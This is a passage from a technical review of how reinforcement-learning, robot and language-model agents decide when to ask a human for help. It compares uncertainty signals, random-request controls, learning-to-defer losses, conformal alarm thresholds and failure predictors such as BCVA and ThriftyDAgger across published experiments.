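A video from Charpentier and colleagues' experiments shows that an unfamiliar situation is not always dangerous. They recorded an agent with an evidential network in Lunar Lander while disturbing the state. With a moderate disturbance, the lander avoided crashing, but the agent's uncertainty rose as the lander moved away from the landing zone. With a strong disturbance, uncertainty rose much further as the lander neared the ground and crashed. A threshold low enough to trigger a warning before the crash might also have triggered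 one in the first case, where the agent needed no help.

Conversely, a state can look ordinary and still lead to failure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN that had learned Lunar Lander, using nine types of fault, including altered observations, delayed observations and changes in how the craft responds to actions. Several detectors identified altered observations and sudden changes of regime very accurately, but delays and changed responses remained difficult to detect.

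Value-network uncertainty can miss the danger caused by delayed observations. Suppose the lander receives each observation half a second late. Each one is still a normal observation that the agent has seen many times, so the Q-values and the disagreement between them are normal too. The agent then brakes correctly for the height it was at half a second earlier. No signal that depends only on the current observation can detect this fault until the flight becomes unusual.

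Detectors that also use the previous step have a better chance in principle. One of the eight detectors uses an ensemble to predict the next state from the current state and action, and raises its score if even the closest of many sampled predictions is wrong. Another measures how much such predictors disagree. Because these ensembles predict states rather than Q-values, the benchmark does not settle the dispute between Charpentier and Sedlmeier.

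Mittag and colleagues also compare each faulty run with normal runs at the same time step, which is important for any task with distinct phases. A lander's state near the ground always differs from its state at the start, so without this comparison, a score that rises during every descent would seem to detect faults that begin halfway down.

Tests outside reinforcement learning confirm that a method can detect unusual inputs well but still be bad at predicting errors. In one comparison in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), light dropout detected very unusual inputs better than an ensemble did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.81). But the ensemble was better at ranking the model's predictions by how likely they were to be wrong, placing 4th among the methods tested while dropout placed 11th.

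Charpentier's ranking does not hold everywhere, either. *probly* (2026) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar images and found that ensembles were among the best methods and evidential models among the worst, including PostNet, the type that Charpentier and colleagues built into their DQN. This does not refute the earlier result, because images are very different from the eight numbers that a Lunar Lander agent observes. But it suggests that the noise test alone is not enough to choose an estimator for a new task.

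Unfamiliarity can still be a useful warning if the agent tends to fail when something unusual happens. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the agent's return fell as the ensemble's uncertainty rose. In Liu and colleagues' robot tests, described earlier, a check for unfamiliar images predicted failures better than several measures of uncertainty about actions. The link between unfamiliarity and failure has to be tested for each task, because it depends on how well the agent handles unfamiliar states and how often it fails in familiar ones.

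### Early prediction in 2026

Much of the recent work on predicting failure concerns language-model agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. These agents have no Q-values, so their scores do not transfer to a DQN, but the problem of delay is the same.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) asked models to state their confidence as they worked. Their confidence at the final step separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.85 over 15 combinations of models and tasks. The paper concludes that uncertainty early in a run cannot predict failure.

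Other results are less discouraging. *StopLoss* (2026) trained models specifically to predict failure. At the fifth step, these models reached an AUROC of about 0.64 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.49 and 0.45 for the same models without this training. *TRACER* (2026) combines several risk signals. On one set of retail tasks, it flagged 72% of failed runs before they were a fifth of the way through, but this figure does not measure how many successful runs it would have interrupted.

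Even a predictor trained on failures can perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. *DreamTest* (2026) predicts which test scenarios will make a reinforcement learning agent fail. It matched or beat the alternatives on all five sets of unfamiliar scenarios, but on one of them its AUROC was only 0.63.

A high AUROC may also mislead if it comes from recognising hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails in 9 of 10 runs on a hard level and in 1 of 10 on an easy one. A signal that is always 1 on the hard level and 0 on the easy one has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Within either level its AUROC is 0.5, because it never changes. A person could use it to choose which levels to supervise, but not to decide when to take over.

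*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found almost the same thing in language-model agents. A score based only on task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.945 across all runs but 0.5 among runs of the same task. Monitors based on the run itself were weak early on. In the paper's simulations, stopping a run early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

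The CoinRun test pooled 1,000 levels, so part of its score may come from recognising difficult levels. A fairer test of a rule for requesting help would compare dangerous and safe moments within the same level and count only alarms that come while the agent can still change the outcome.

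## What happened when help was actually given

Some researchers have gone beyond AUROC by letting the agent ask for help and comparing its score with and without it.

### One person, three policies

Du and colleagues had a person help a plain DQN, a Bayesian DQN and a Bayesian behaviour-cloning policy on the same task, Lunar Lander. No other work discussed here compares all three. The team also planned to use the game Breakout and a highway simulator, but could not train a good enough agent for either.

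The Bayesian DQN was hard to train. At first its target network was Bayesian too, so every target was an average over several draws of the weights. The average was inaccurate unless it used many draws, which made training extremely slow. Du and colleagues therefore switched to an ordinary target network, which gives a single set of Q-values for each state. This made training practical, but such targets do not propagate uncertainty back from later states.

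The cloned policy copied an expert that was also a trained agent. During recording, the unfinished clone chose some actions so the data would include states the expert would not have reached.

The test went as follows:

1. The person flew the lander by hand for about 30 minutes.
2. The person practised shared control, with requests at random moments.
3. Each policy made eight landing attempts alone and eight with help. The plain DQN asked when the variance across its four Q-values was low. The Bayesian policies asked when their variance over 50 draws of the weights was high.

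All three policies made about six to eight requests per attempt. This makes the comparison fairer, since no policy could score well merely because the person flew most of the descent.

The plain DQN scored highest both with and without help. The cloned policy improved the most. Without help, its scores varied widely and it failed outright far more often than the other two.

These results do not show which signal is best, because the policies differed in skill as well as in signal. For example, if one policy averages −50 alone and 0 with help, and another averages −250 alone and −120 with help, the first has the higher score and the second has the larger gain. Skill alone could explain both differences, because a good policy scores well whatever signal it uses and almost any help improves a bad one.

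To isolate the effect of the signal's timing, the same policy would also have to be tested with the same number of requests made at random moments. If random requests raised the second policy's score from −250 to −130, the signal's timing would account for only 10 of the 130 points gained. Du and colleagues had already built such a system for the practice runs, but they did not score those runs.

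Each condition also had only eight attempts. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard error is about 35 for an average of eight attempts and 50 for the difference between two such averages. A couple of lucky attempts, like the two in which a late request let the person slow the plain DQN's craft before touchdown, can change the ranking.

### Random requests as a control

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) included the random control in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent learned CoinRun in levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin was in a random place, and the agent tended to ignore it and keep running right. Instead of a person, a second agent trained on the test levels acted as the expert. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at the same request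 rate, which is the share of time steps in which the agent asked for help.

Five of the signals came from the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action or the entropy. The agent scored higher with help triggered by any of these five than it did without help, and the five did not differ significantly from each other. But an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five, so the gains over no help don't show that these signals were useful for choosing when to ask.

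The likely reason is timing. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, where it had always found the coin in training and now found nothing, and rarely asked when it came to the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often steer the agent to the coin before the agent passed it.

Much better timing was possible. Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy on the test levels to choose, at every step, between the agent's action and the expert's. It scored far higher than requesting help at random, and higher even than the expert playing alone, but it is impractical because it needs the test levels in advance. When this policy received the screen image, it chose the expert's action in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and in none of the others. When it received the agent's internal features instead, it chose the expert's action less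 often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The agent's features apparently contain no information about the coin, in which case no signal computed from them can respond to the coin being in the wrong place.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents trained without access to an expert and faced unfamiliar versions of the task in testing. The score subtracted a penalty for each step the expert controlled, and was averaged over penalties ranging from zero to the expert's average reward per step.

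No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in advance on simulated test conditions, often matched or beat asking based on the agent's confidence. The confidence-based methods clearly beat a detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments. A policy trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 environments.

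None of these experiments used Q-value variance or a Bayesian network, so they do not show that those signals would do worse than random requests. But they do show that improving on the unaided agent is easy, so even a poor signal would be expected to produce an improvement like the one Du and colleagues found.

Experiments with people are rarer, and the best of them also lacks this control. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, each participant supervised the robot under three conditions in random order: no alerts, alerts from the fixed rule, and alerts from the learned policy. Comparing each person's results across conditions removes much of the variation in skill that can distort small studies. The robot explored 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 678 with the learned policy. Participants also rated their workload lowest with the learned policy. About 63% of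 its alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress, compared with 47% for the fixed rule.

Participants had a second task, checking photographs of objects the robot had found, and some said the alerts reminded them to look at the robot again. An alert at a random moment would do that too, so part of the learned policy's advantage over having no alerts may have little to do with timing. The number of reminders cannot explain the whole gain, though, because the learned policy raised fewer alerts than the fixed rule and still did better.

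### Advice to an agent that is still learning

Most comparisons of uncertainty signals take place during training. The agent asks a teacher (usually another program) what to do, follows the advice and learns from the outcome. The researchers then test the agent without the teacher, so the score measures what the agent has learned, not how much the advice helped at the time.

An agent in training benefits from advice in any state where it has a lot to learn, even if a mistake there would be harmless. After training, the agent learns nothing from the answer, so a request is useful only if it improves the current run. Requests about a state should also stop during training as experience reduces the agent's uncertainty about it. Once the weights are fixed, an agent that asks for help at a certain ledge will keep asking there on later runs.

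In this training setting, Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP, a method in which the agent asks for advice when the variance across its network's heads is high. They compared it with learning alone, advice at random moments and importance advising, which uses the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values.

In the gridworld, a perfect teacher could give up to 700 steps of advice over 1,000 training episodes. Over 200 repetitions, agents with RCMP did better than those with random advice or none. They did about as well as those with importance advising, although the paper's summary says RCMP is better in general. The RCMP agents also used less advice because they stopped asking once their uncertainty had fallen, while agents with random or importance advising used all 700 steps.

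Timing alone may not explain RCMP's lead over random advice. In the gridworld, an RCMP agent that asked for advice kept receiving it until the episode ended. Da Silva and colleagues do not say whether a random request did the same. If a random request brought advice on only a single action, RCMP's agents would also have benefited from seeing complete, successful routes.

The other test was Pong, where the agents learned with A3C, which trains a policy together with an estimate of each state's value. The signal was the variance of that estimate, so this did not test Q-value variance. *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) gives the budget as 10,000 pieces of advice over 3 million training steps. RCMP had the highest total score of the four methods and again used less advice. The main paper plots 90% confidence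 intervals for the gridworld but, with only 20 repetitions, 60% intervals for Pong. The usual 95% intervals for Pong would be more than twice as wide, so the result is less certain than the plots suggest.

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) reports an independent comparison using DQNs. The uncertainty signal was the variance of the chosen action's Q-value, estimated using a final layer with learned random noise in its weights. The table gives the average final score in five simplified Atari games, relative to an agent that takes the teacher's advice from the first step until the budget runs out.

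| When the agent asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When it is uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the state is unfamiliar | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| When it has had little advice on similar states | +20.3% | +17.1% |

Asking for help when uncertain worked better than asking at random with the small budget, but not with the large one. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the methods for the small budget, which may explain part of the difference. The ranking also varied by game. With the small budget, the agent that asked when uncertain averaged 21.7 points in Asterix, compared with 16.0 for the agent that asked at random, but the two were level in Breakout. Large budgets slowed learning in several games, apparently because an agent that follows the teacher for too long gets too little experience with its own policy.

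In one gridworld experiment, which comes closer to the situation of a finished agent, the teacher became available only after the first 25,000 of 100,000 training steps. By then the agent had settled on a poor policy and its uncertainty was low, so it failed to learn from the teacher. A finished agent with a consistent flaw has the same problem from its first day of use.

### Three estimates of uncertainty, one teacher

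Nuttall kept the RCMP request rule but changed how the uncertainty was estimated. A DQN in training asked a trained DQN for advice when the average variance over its actions exceeded a threshold. The variance came from an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a variance network, which learns the noise in its own training targets. The budget was 2,000 pieces of advice, and each result is an average over 15 training runs. The tasks included CartPole, Acrobot, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley.

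The table shows the area under the learning curve, which is higher for agents that learn sooner or perform better by the end of training.

| Task | Variance network | Ensemble | Dropout | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,463 | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,166 |
| Acrobot | −11,154 | −12,857 | −13,959 | −15,176 |
| Mountain Car | −10,906 | −10,818 | −11,506 | −11,712 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,967 | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,135 |

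The variance network performed significantly better than the ensemble on CartPole and Acrobot, but the two did not clearly differ on the other two tasks. The Lunar Lander results have standard errors of up to 950, so they are only weak evidence that advice helped.

The agents asked for advice at very different times, as the next table shows.

| Advice used by | Variance network | Ensemble | Dropout |
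|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, episode 30 | 262 | 1 | 2,000 |
| CartPole, episode 100 | 409 | 1,653 | 2,000 |
| Acrobot, episode 150 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mountain Car, episode 150 | 2,000 | 174 | 780 |
| Lunar Lander, episode 150 | 1,924 | 427 | 2,000 |

Much of this comes from the threshold. Nuttall used the same one for all three methods on a task, although their variances differ widely in size. On CartPole, the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold of 0.3 for the first 30 episodes, when advice would probably have been most useful. Dropout's variance kept growing as the agent improved and never fell below 0.3 after episode 15, so the agent would have kept asking if its budget hadn't run out. Sedlmeier and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their gridworld, where uncertainty in the familiar environment fell reliably during training for the ensembles but not for dropout.

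Something besides advice affected the early CartPole scores. By episode 30, the dropout agent had received 2,000 pieces of advice and scored 30, while an agent with no advice scored 49. The agent with the variance network had received 262 pieces and scored 165.

A likely reason is that two of the methods also change how the agent learns. The variance network chooses the actions itself, and its loss gives noisy targets less weight. The ensemble acts on the average of several networks, which can improve play even without advice. Only the dropout agent acts with an ordinary DQN, using a separate dropout network just to measure uncertainty. The gap between dropout and no advice therefore measures the effect of advice alone, while the larger gaps for the other two methods may include faster learning unrelated to advice. Nuttall did not separate the two effects by training an ensemble or a variance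 network without advice, and did not test an agent that asked for advice at random.

In the standard versions of CartPole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, only the starting position is random. The variance that Nuttall's network learned there must therefore come mostly from its own errors and from targets that shift during training. Nuttall presents the network as a way to use aleatoric uncertainty, but its success on CartPole and Acrobot is not evidence that randomness in the environment is a good reason to ask for help.

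### A threshold that adapts to the agent's score

To avoid tuning a threshold for every task and method, Nuttall proposes one that adapts during training:

1. The program stores the agent's recent uncertainty readings and its recent episode scores.
2. The agent asks if its current reading is higher than a share *q* of the recent ones. At the start, *q* is 0.75.
3. If the latest episode's score is below the recent average, *q* falls by 0.05, to a minimum of about 0.5. Otherwise it rises by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.999.

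If the readings keep the same distribution, the agent asks for help in about 25% of steps at *q* = 0.75 and 5% at *q* = 0.95. In a 200-step CartPole episode, requests would fall from about 50 to 10 as the agent improves. Multiplying every reading by 100 would not change when the agent asks, so the rule does not depend on the scale of the readings.

With dropout on CartPole, the new rule cut advice by a third. Rewards on the first three tasks were similar to those with a fixed threshold, but the ranking changed completely on Lunar Lander.

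| Lunar Lander | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Variance network | 1,967 | 3,227 |
| Ensemble | 1,992 | 934 |
| Dropout | 1,858 | 1,557 |
| No advice | 1,135 | 1,135 |

The ensemble was nominally the best method with a fixed threshold but the worst with the adaptive one, where it did worse than learning without advice. Neither the ensemble's drop nor the variance network's rise is much larger than its standard error, so chance may explain much of the reversal. Still, the table shows that a ranking of signals means little without the rule that turns them into requests for advice.

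The adaptive rule would be harder to use after training. It needs a score for every episode, which a simulator provides automatically but which may not be available for a robot in a warehouse. The rule also compares each reading with recent ones, so the agent keeps asking for help at a similar rate even when every recent state has been safe.

### What the calibration test measured

Nuttall also tested whether the three methods' uncertainty estimates are the right size, starting with a simple curve-fitting task. The 2,000 training points followed the line y = x with random noise added, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the left, 1 in the middle and 3 on the right. For a range of confidence levels, Nuttall compared the stated frequency with the observed one and summed the squared differences.

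The error was 0.003 for the variance network, 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. Nuttall concludes that dropout and the ensemble underestimate the true uncertainty.

This criticism is unfair to ensembles and dropout, because the test measures the noise in individual data points and neither method estimates that. Suppose three networks in an ensemble predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at x = 2, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.08, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.87 to 2.13. Only about 4% of new data points fall inside it, so the ensemble fails the test badly. But the true average at that point is 2, and after 2,000 examples the ensemble's very low uncertainty about it is justified. Nuttall's own background chapter describes ensembles and dropout as measures of epistemic uncertainty and variance networks as a measure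 of noise. A fair test for ensembles and dropout would check how often their intervals contain the true line.

The test on Q-values, in which none of the three methods was well calibrated, has a similar problem because it uses the returns of individual episodes. The ensemble and dropout estimate uncertainty about the *average* return, so their intervals should be narrower than the spread of single episodes. The variance network estimates the noise in a one-step target, which can also be much smaller than the spread of the return. All three methods could estimate these quantities correctly and still seem overconfident in this test.

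On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, yet the variance network's requests for advice were no worse. Nuttall suggests that calibration may therefore matter less than expected when deciding whether to ask for help. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the test measures something that neither method estimates.

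## Turning a signal into a request

Whether an agent should ask for help depends on the risk of failure, how bad the failure would be, how much a person would lower the risk, and how disruptive the interruption would be. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to decide.

### The cost rule

An agent should ask when the expected loss that the person avoids is greater than the cost of asking:

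(risk alone − risk with help) × loss from failure > cost of asking

Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a request costs 5.

| Risk alone | Risk with help | Expected loss avoided | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | Yes |
| 90% | 88% | 2 | No |

With any risk threshold between 10% and 90%, the agent makes the wrong decision in both states. It doesn't ask for help in the first, where the benefit of help outweighs the downside of asking, but does ask in the second, where the person can hardly help.

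Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define the general form of this quantity, the intervention advantage, as the expected utility after an intervention minus the expected utility of continuing without one. They point out that equal risks of failure can call for different decisions. A language-model agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to undo.

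An agent that continues now can still ask later. In the first state in the table, asking immediately adds 5 to the expected loss and leaves a 2% crash risk, for a total expected loss of 7. Suppose instead that the agent waits a second, the problem clears up by itself in 80% of cases, and the agent asks in the other 20%. Requests then add 1 on average. Even if the delay raises the overall crash risk to 3%, the total is only 4, so waiting is better. Close to the ground, the same delay could leave the person too little time to act.

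The burden on the person also depends on how often control switches between them and the agent. *ThriftyDAgger* measures this burden as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the average takeover length. If switching takes as long as ten actions, three takeovers of five actions each have a burden of 3 × (10 + 5) = 45, while a single takeover of 15 actions has a burden of 25.

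A DQN's Q-values are at least on the same scale as these losses, but they only estimate the result if the agent stays in control, not the result if a human helps. A cloned policy doesn't estimate either result.

### Learning to defer

One way to include the person's ability is to train the handover decision together with the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this for single decisions, such as classifying an image or a chest X-ray. A classifier *h* proposes an answer to the input *x*, and a "rejector" *r* decides who answers. The classifier's answer counts if r(x) = 0 and the expert's if r(x) = 1. Training should minimise the average of

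ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1[r(x) = 0] + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1[r(x) = 1]

where *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the expert's answer, and ℓ and ℓ_exp are the costs of the two decisions. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every mistake costs 1 and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

The most uncertain state is therefore not always the best one to hand over. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of choosing correctly in one state and the person has a 52% chance. In another state, the agent's chance is 85% and the person's is 99%. The agent is much less certain in the first state, but handing it over raises the chance of a correct choice by only 2 percentage points, compared with 14 in the second. An agent with one request left should save it for the second state. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent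 Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fixed penalty on top of the expert's errors. With a penalty of 0.05 per request, only the second handover is worthwhile.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier as usual and then comparing its confidence with the expert's can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of inputs, and no straight line can separate the answers in that group. A linear classifier fitted to all the data is likely to do badly on both groups. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

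Their practical method adds one output to the network, the probability p_defer of handing over. The loss for each example is

−ln p_y − 1[m = y] ln p_defer

where p_y is the probability of the correct answer. If the expert got the example wrong, the second term is zero and the network learns only to answer correctly. If the expert got it right, deferring also lowers the loss. The method needs the expert's answers to a sample of training examples. It also treats each decision as separate, whereas a handover to a pilot changes all the states that follow.

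*PACT* (2026) uses a similar objective to train a robot assistant to ask questions. Its loss is

c_err · e · P(not asking) + c_ask · P(asking)

where c_err and c_ask are the costs of an error and a question, and *e* is 1 if not asking would lead to a wrong decision. The robot asks when P(asking) exceeds c_ask/c_err, which is 5% with the costs used above. That threshold would be right for the probability of an *error*. But training already pushes P(asking) towards 1 where the error probability is above 5% and towards 0 elsewhere, so the rule counts the costs twice and leans towards asking. The loss also has no term for mistakes in the person's answer.

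### When failures are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 steps precede a failure, and a detector flags 90% of those steps and 5% of the others. Because failures are rare, as in the earlier example, only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct.

That may still be acceptable. If each correct alarm avoids a loss of 80 and every alarm causes a loss of 5, the alarms avoid a total loss of 7,200 and cause a loss of 2,925, for a net benefit of 4,275. If each correct alarm avoids a loss of only 20, the alarms cause more loss than they avoid.

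A stricter threshold might catch 60% of the dangerous steps with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, raising about 110 alarms, 60 of them correct. At 80 points per correct alarm, the net benefit is about 4,250 points, almost the same as before with a fifth of the interruptions. The stricter threshold is probably the better choice, because people may start to ignore alarms that are mostly false, and a fixed penalty per alarm doesn't account for this.

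These figures count each step separately, but several dangerous steps often lead to the same crash, which one good handover could prevent. Counting whole runs is often more useful.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. Unlike the threshold search by Lee and colleagues, it needs no expert to take over in trial runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a simple version for robots with two arms:

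1. The program records the score at every step of a set of successful runs.
2. It smooths the scores over the last 50 readings, giving the most weight to the latest, so that a single spike has little effect.
3. It keeps the highest smoothed score from each run.
4. It sets the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of these maximum scores, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate.

The exact position matters in a small sample. With *n* maximum scores in ascending order, the usual choice, which *SentryVLA* (2026) also uses in its proof, is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 19 runs and α = 10%, this is position 18, the second-highest score. If a new run resembles the other 19, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, a 10% chance. Eight runs are too few for a 10% guarantee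 because the formula gives position 9, which doesn't exist. A 1% guarantee needs at least 99 runs.

Because the threshold comes from each run's highest score, the guarantee covers the whole run. Agia's formal statement is that the probability of a false alarm at *any* point in a new successful run is at most the chosen level. Thresholds set on single readings give a much weaker guarantee. With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a successful run of 200 steps has ten false alarms on average. *SentryVLA* acknowledges that its guarantee covers only one proposed action, not a whole run.

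The guarantee also does not cover how many failures the detector catches. Random scores would satisfy it, but would flag failed runs no more often than successful ones of the same length. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore measures performance in unfamiliar conditions by experiment.

Some scores rise towards the end of every run, so a constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there may miss early trouble. Functional conformal prediction varies the threshold over time, based on how the score normally develops in successful runs. But a robot in unfamiliar conditions may work faster or slower, so step 100 may fall at a different stage of the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* keeps its threshold constant for this reason.

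### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration sample. Clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can break it. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a detector that predicts failure from a robot policy's internal features. They added runs with distracting objects and paraphrased instructions to the calibration data.

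In simulation with the policy π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, from 0.71 to 0.74. Also training the detector on such runs raised it to 0.75. On a real robot, the two changes together raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54. But most of the real runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.73.

A new policy can also invalidate the calibration, even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, calibrated a world model so that 90% of its prediction sets should contain the next outcome. Under the strongest change of policy they tested, only 55.0% did. They then gave more weight to calibration examples whose states and actions were common under the new policy, which raised the figure to 90.9%. Anyone who retrains an agent should therefore recalibrate its threshold too.

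A threshold can become unreliable when the uncertainty signal also affects how often the agent takes readings. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a robot controller that replans more often when it is uncertain. About 10% of readings should have exceeded the threshold, but 15.6% did in ordinary runs and 33.3% did with the adaptive controller, which takes extra readings in the states where uncertainty is high.

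Requests for help cause a related problem because, after a takeover, the agent continues from a state the person's actions led to, which may be unlike any in the calibration runs. The guarantee should still hold for the first alarm in each run, because until then the agent behaves as it did during calibration, but later alarms need a separate test.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that sensor drift and hardware wear also gradually change the data. It adds that successive readings are correlated, which violates the assumptions behind the guarantee. Using one score per run avoids the correlation within a run, but not slow drift from one run to the next.

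A more demanding procedure, Learn-then-Test, provides a threshold only if the calibration data support its targets for both the false alarm rate and the share of failures caught early. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) found that under changed conditions, Learn-then-Test met its targets in far more runs than two conformal methods met theirs.

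Limits on both rates also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct, if the failure rate is known. Suppose the detector catches at least 70% of failures and flags at most 10% of successes. If 30% of runs fail, at least 75% of alarms are correct. If only 5% fail, the bound drops to 27%. The procedure requires recorded failures, while a conformal threshold requires only successes.

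### Predicting failure directly

With enough recorded failures, a network can learn to predict failure without measuring uncertainty. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) do this in *Asking for Help* because they consider unfamiliarity a poor substitute for predicting failure.

Their method, Behavioral Cloning Value Approximation (BCVA), adds a second output to a cloned policy to estimate the value of the current state. People label each recorded run as a success (r = 1) or a failure (r = −1), and each state in the run gets the training value

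G(s) = γ^Δ r

where Δ is the distance to the end of the run. With γ = 0.98 and distance measured in steps, a state 50 steps before a failure gets −0.36, and one 100 steps before gets −0.13. The network averages over similar states, so a strongly negative output means that failure is both likely and near. One version measures distance by how much the input image changes, so the value stays about the same while the robot stands still.

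The robot had to open latched doors in real meeting rooms. The training data were about 2,900 demonstrations and three-quarters of some 9,000 labelled runs from over 100 earlier policies. The rule was to ask for help when the value stayed at or below −0.15 for 20 frames (two seconds). The table shows the results on more than 2,000 other runs.

| Method | Precision | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
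| Plain failure classifier | 73% | 74% |
| BCVA, distance in time | 82% | 81% |
| BCVA, distance in image change | 86% | 81% |

The plain classifier probably did worse because it learned the same label for every frame of a failed run, even the first frames, before anything had gone wrong. Cutting BCVA's waiting time to half a second lowered its F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.81. However, catching 97% of failures meant accepting 57% false positives.

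Gokmen and colleagues appear to have chosen the best threshold and waiting time on the same runs they used for scoring, so the results may be slightly optimistic. Precision also depends on how often the robot fails. The published figures imply that about a third of the test runs failed and that about 7% of the successful runs triggered an alarm. Precision would fall to about two-thirds if the detection rates stayed the same but the policy failed only 15% of the time, as their deployed one did. BCVA may also underestimate how well an improved policy will do, because it learns its values from the runs of earlier, weaker policies.

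### Asking for either of two reasons

*ThriftyDAgger* combines an uncertainty signal with a learned chance of success. The robot asks for help if either of these is above its threshold:

- **Novelty** is the disagreement among five cloned networks, each trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
- **Risk** is 1 minus the Q-value of the robot's proposed action. This Q-value comes from a separate network that learns to predict whether the robot will reach its goal.

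Risk can identify familiar but delicate steps, such as placing a ring over a peg, where the cloned networks may agree and still fail. Novelty identifies unfamiliar states, where the predicted chance of success is unreliable.

The supervisor chooses a request budget, for example 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of past readings. Like Nuttall's adaptive threshold, this method works for signals of any scale, but it doesn't establish how much danger justifies a request. The robot regains control only when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below its median. Because this condition is stricter than the one for keeping control, control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

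In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The researchers also removed each signal in turn.

| Version | Successes alone | Successes with help | Human actions per successful run with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 21.3 |
| Without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2.5 |
| Without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 9.8 |

This suggests that both signals are useful, but the comparison is uneven because each version trained its own policy on the help it had requested, and the full version received the most help in both training and testing. The difference between 18 and 20 successes could also be chance. Disagreement alone did well when a person was available, while risk alone seldom led to a request and missed many failures.

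In another study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With *ThriftyDAgger*, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions. With the best alternative that made its own requests, they completed 5.1 tasks with 10.0 interventions. Participants also found more matching pairs of cards with *ThriftyDAgger*, 33.0 compared with 20.9. The alternative based its requests on how far the robot's action was likely to differ from the person's, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement alone would have done as well.

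### Learning the value of a request

Jiang and colleagues treat asking as an action. Their network has one Q-value for continuing alone and one for alerting the person, and the robot takes the option with the higher value. The penalty-based method compared with HULA also learned when to call an expert, but it needed about 70,000 live calls. Jiang and colleagues' network learned from 134 recorded episodes in a simulator, with the following rewards.

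| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new | −1 |
| Alert, the person helps, and progress follows | +6 to +11 |
| Alert, the person helps, but no progress follows | −1 |
| Alert, no help, but the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, no help, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

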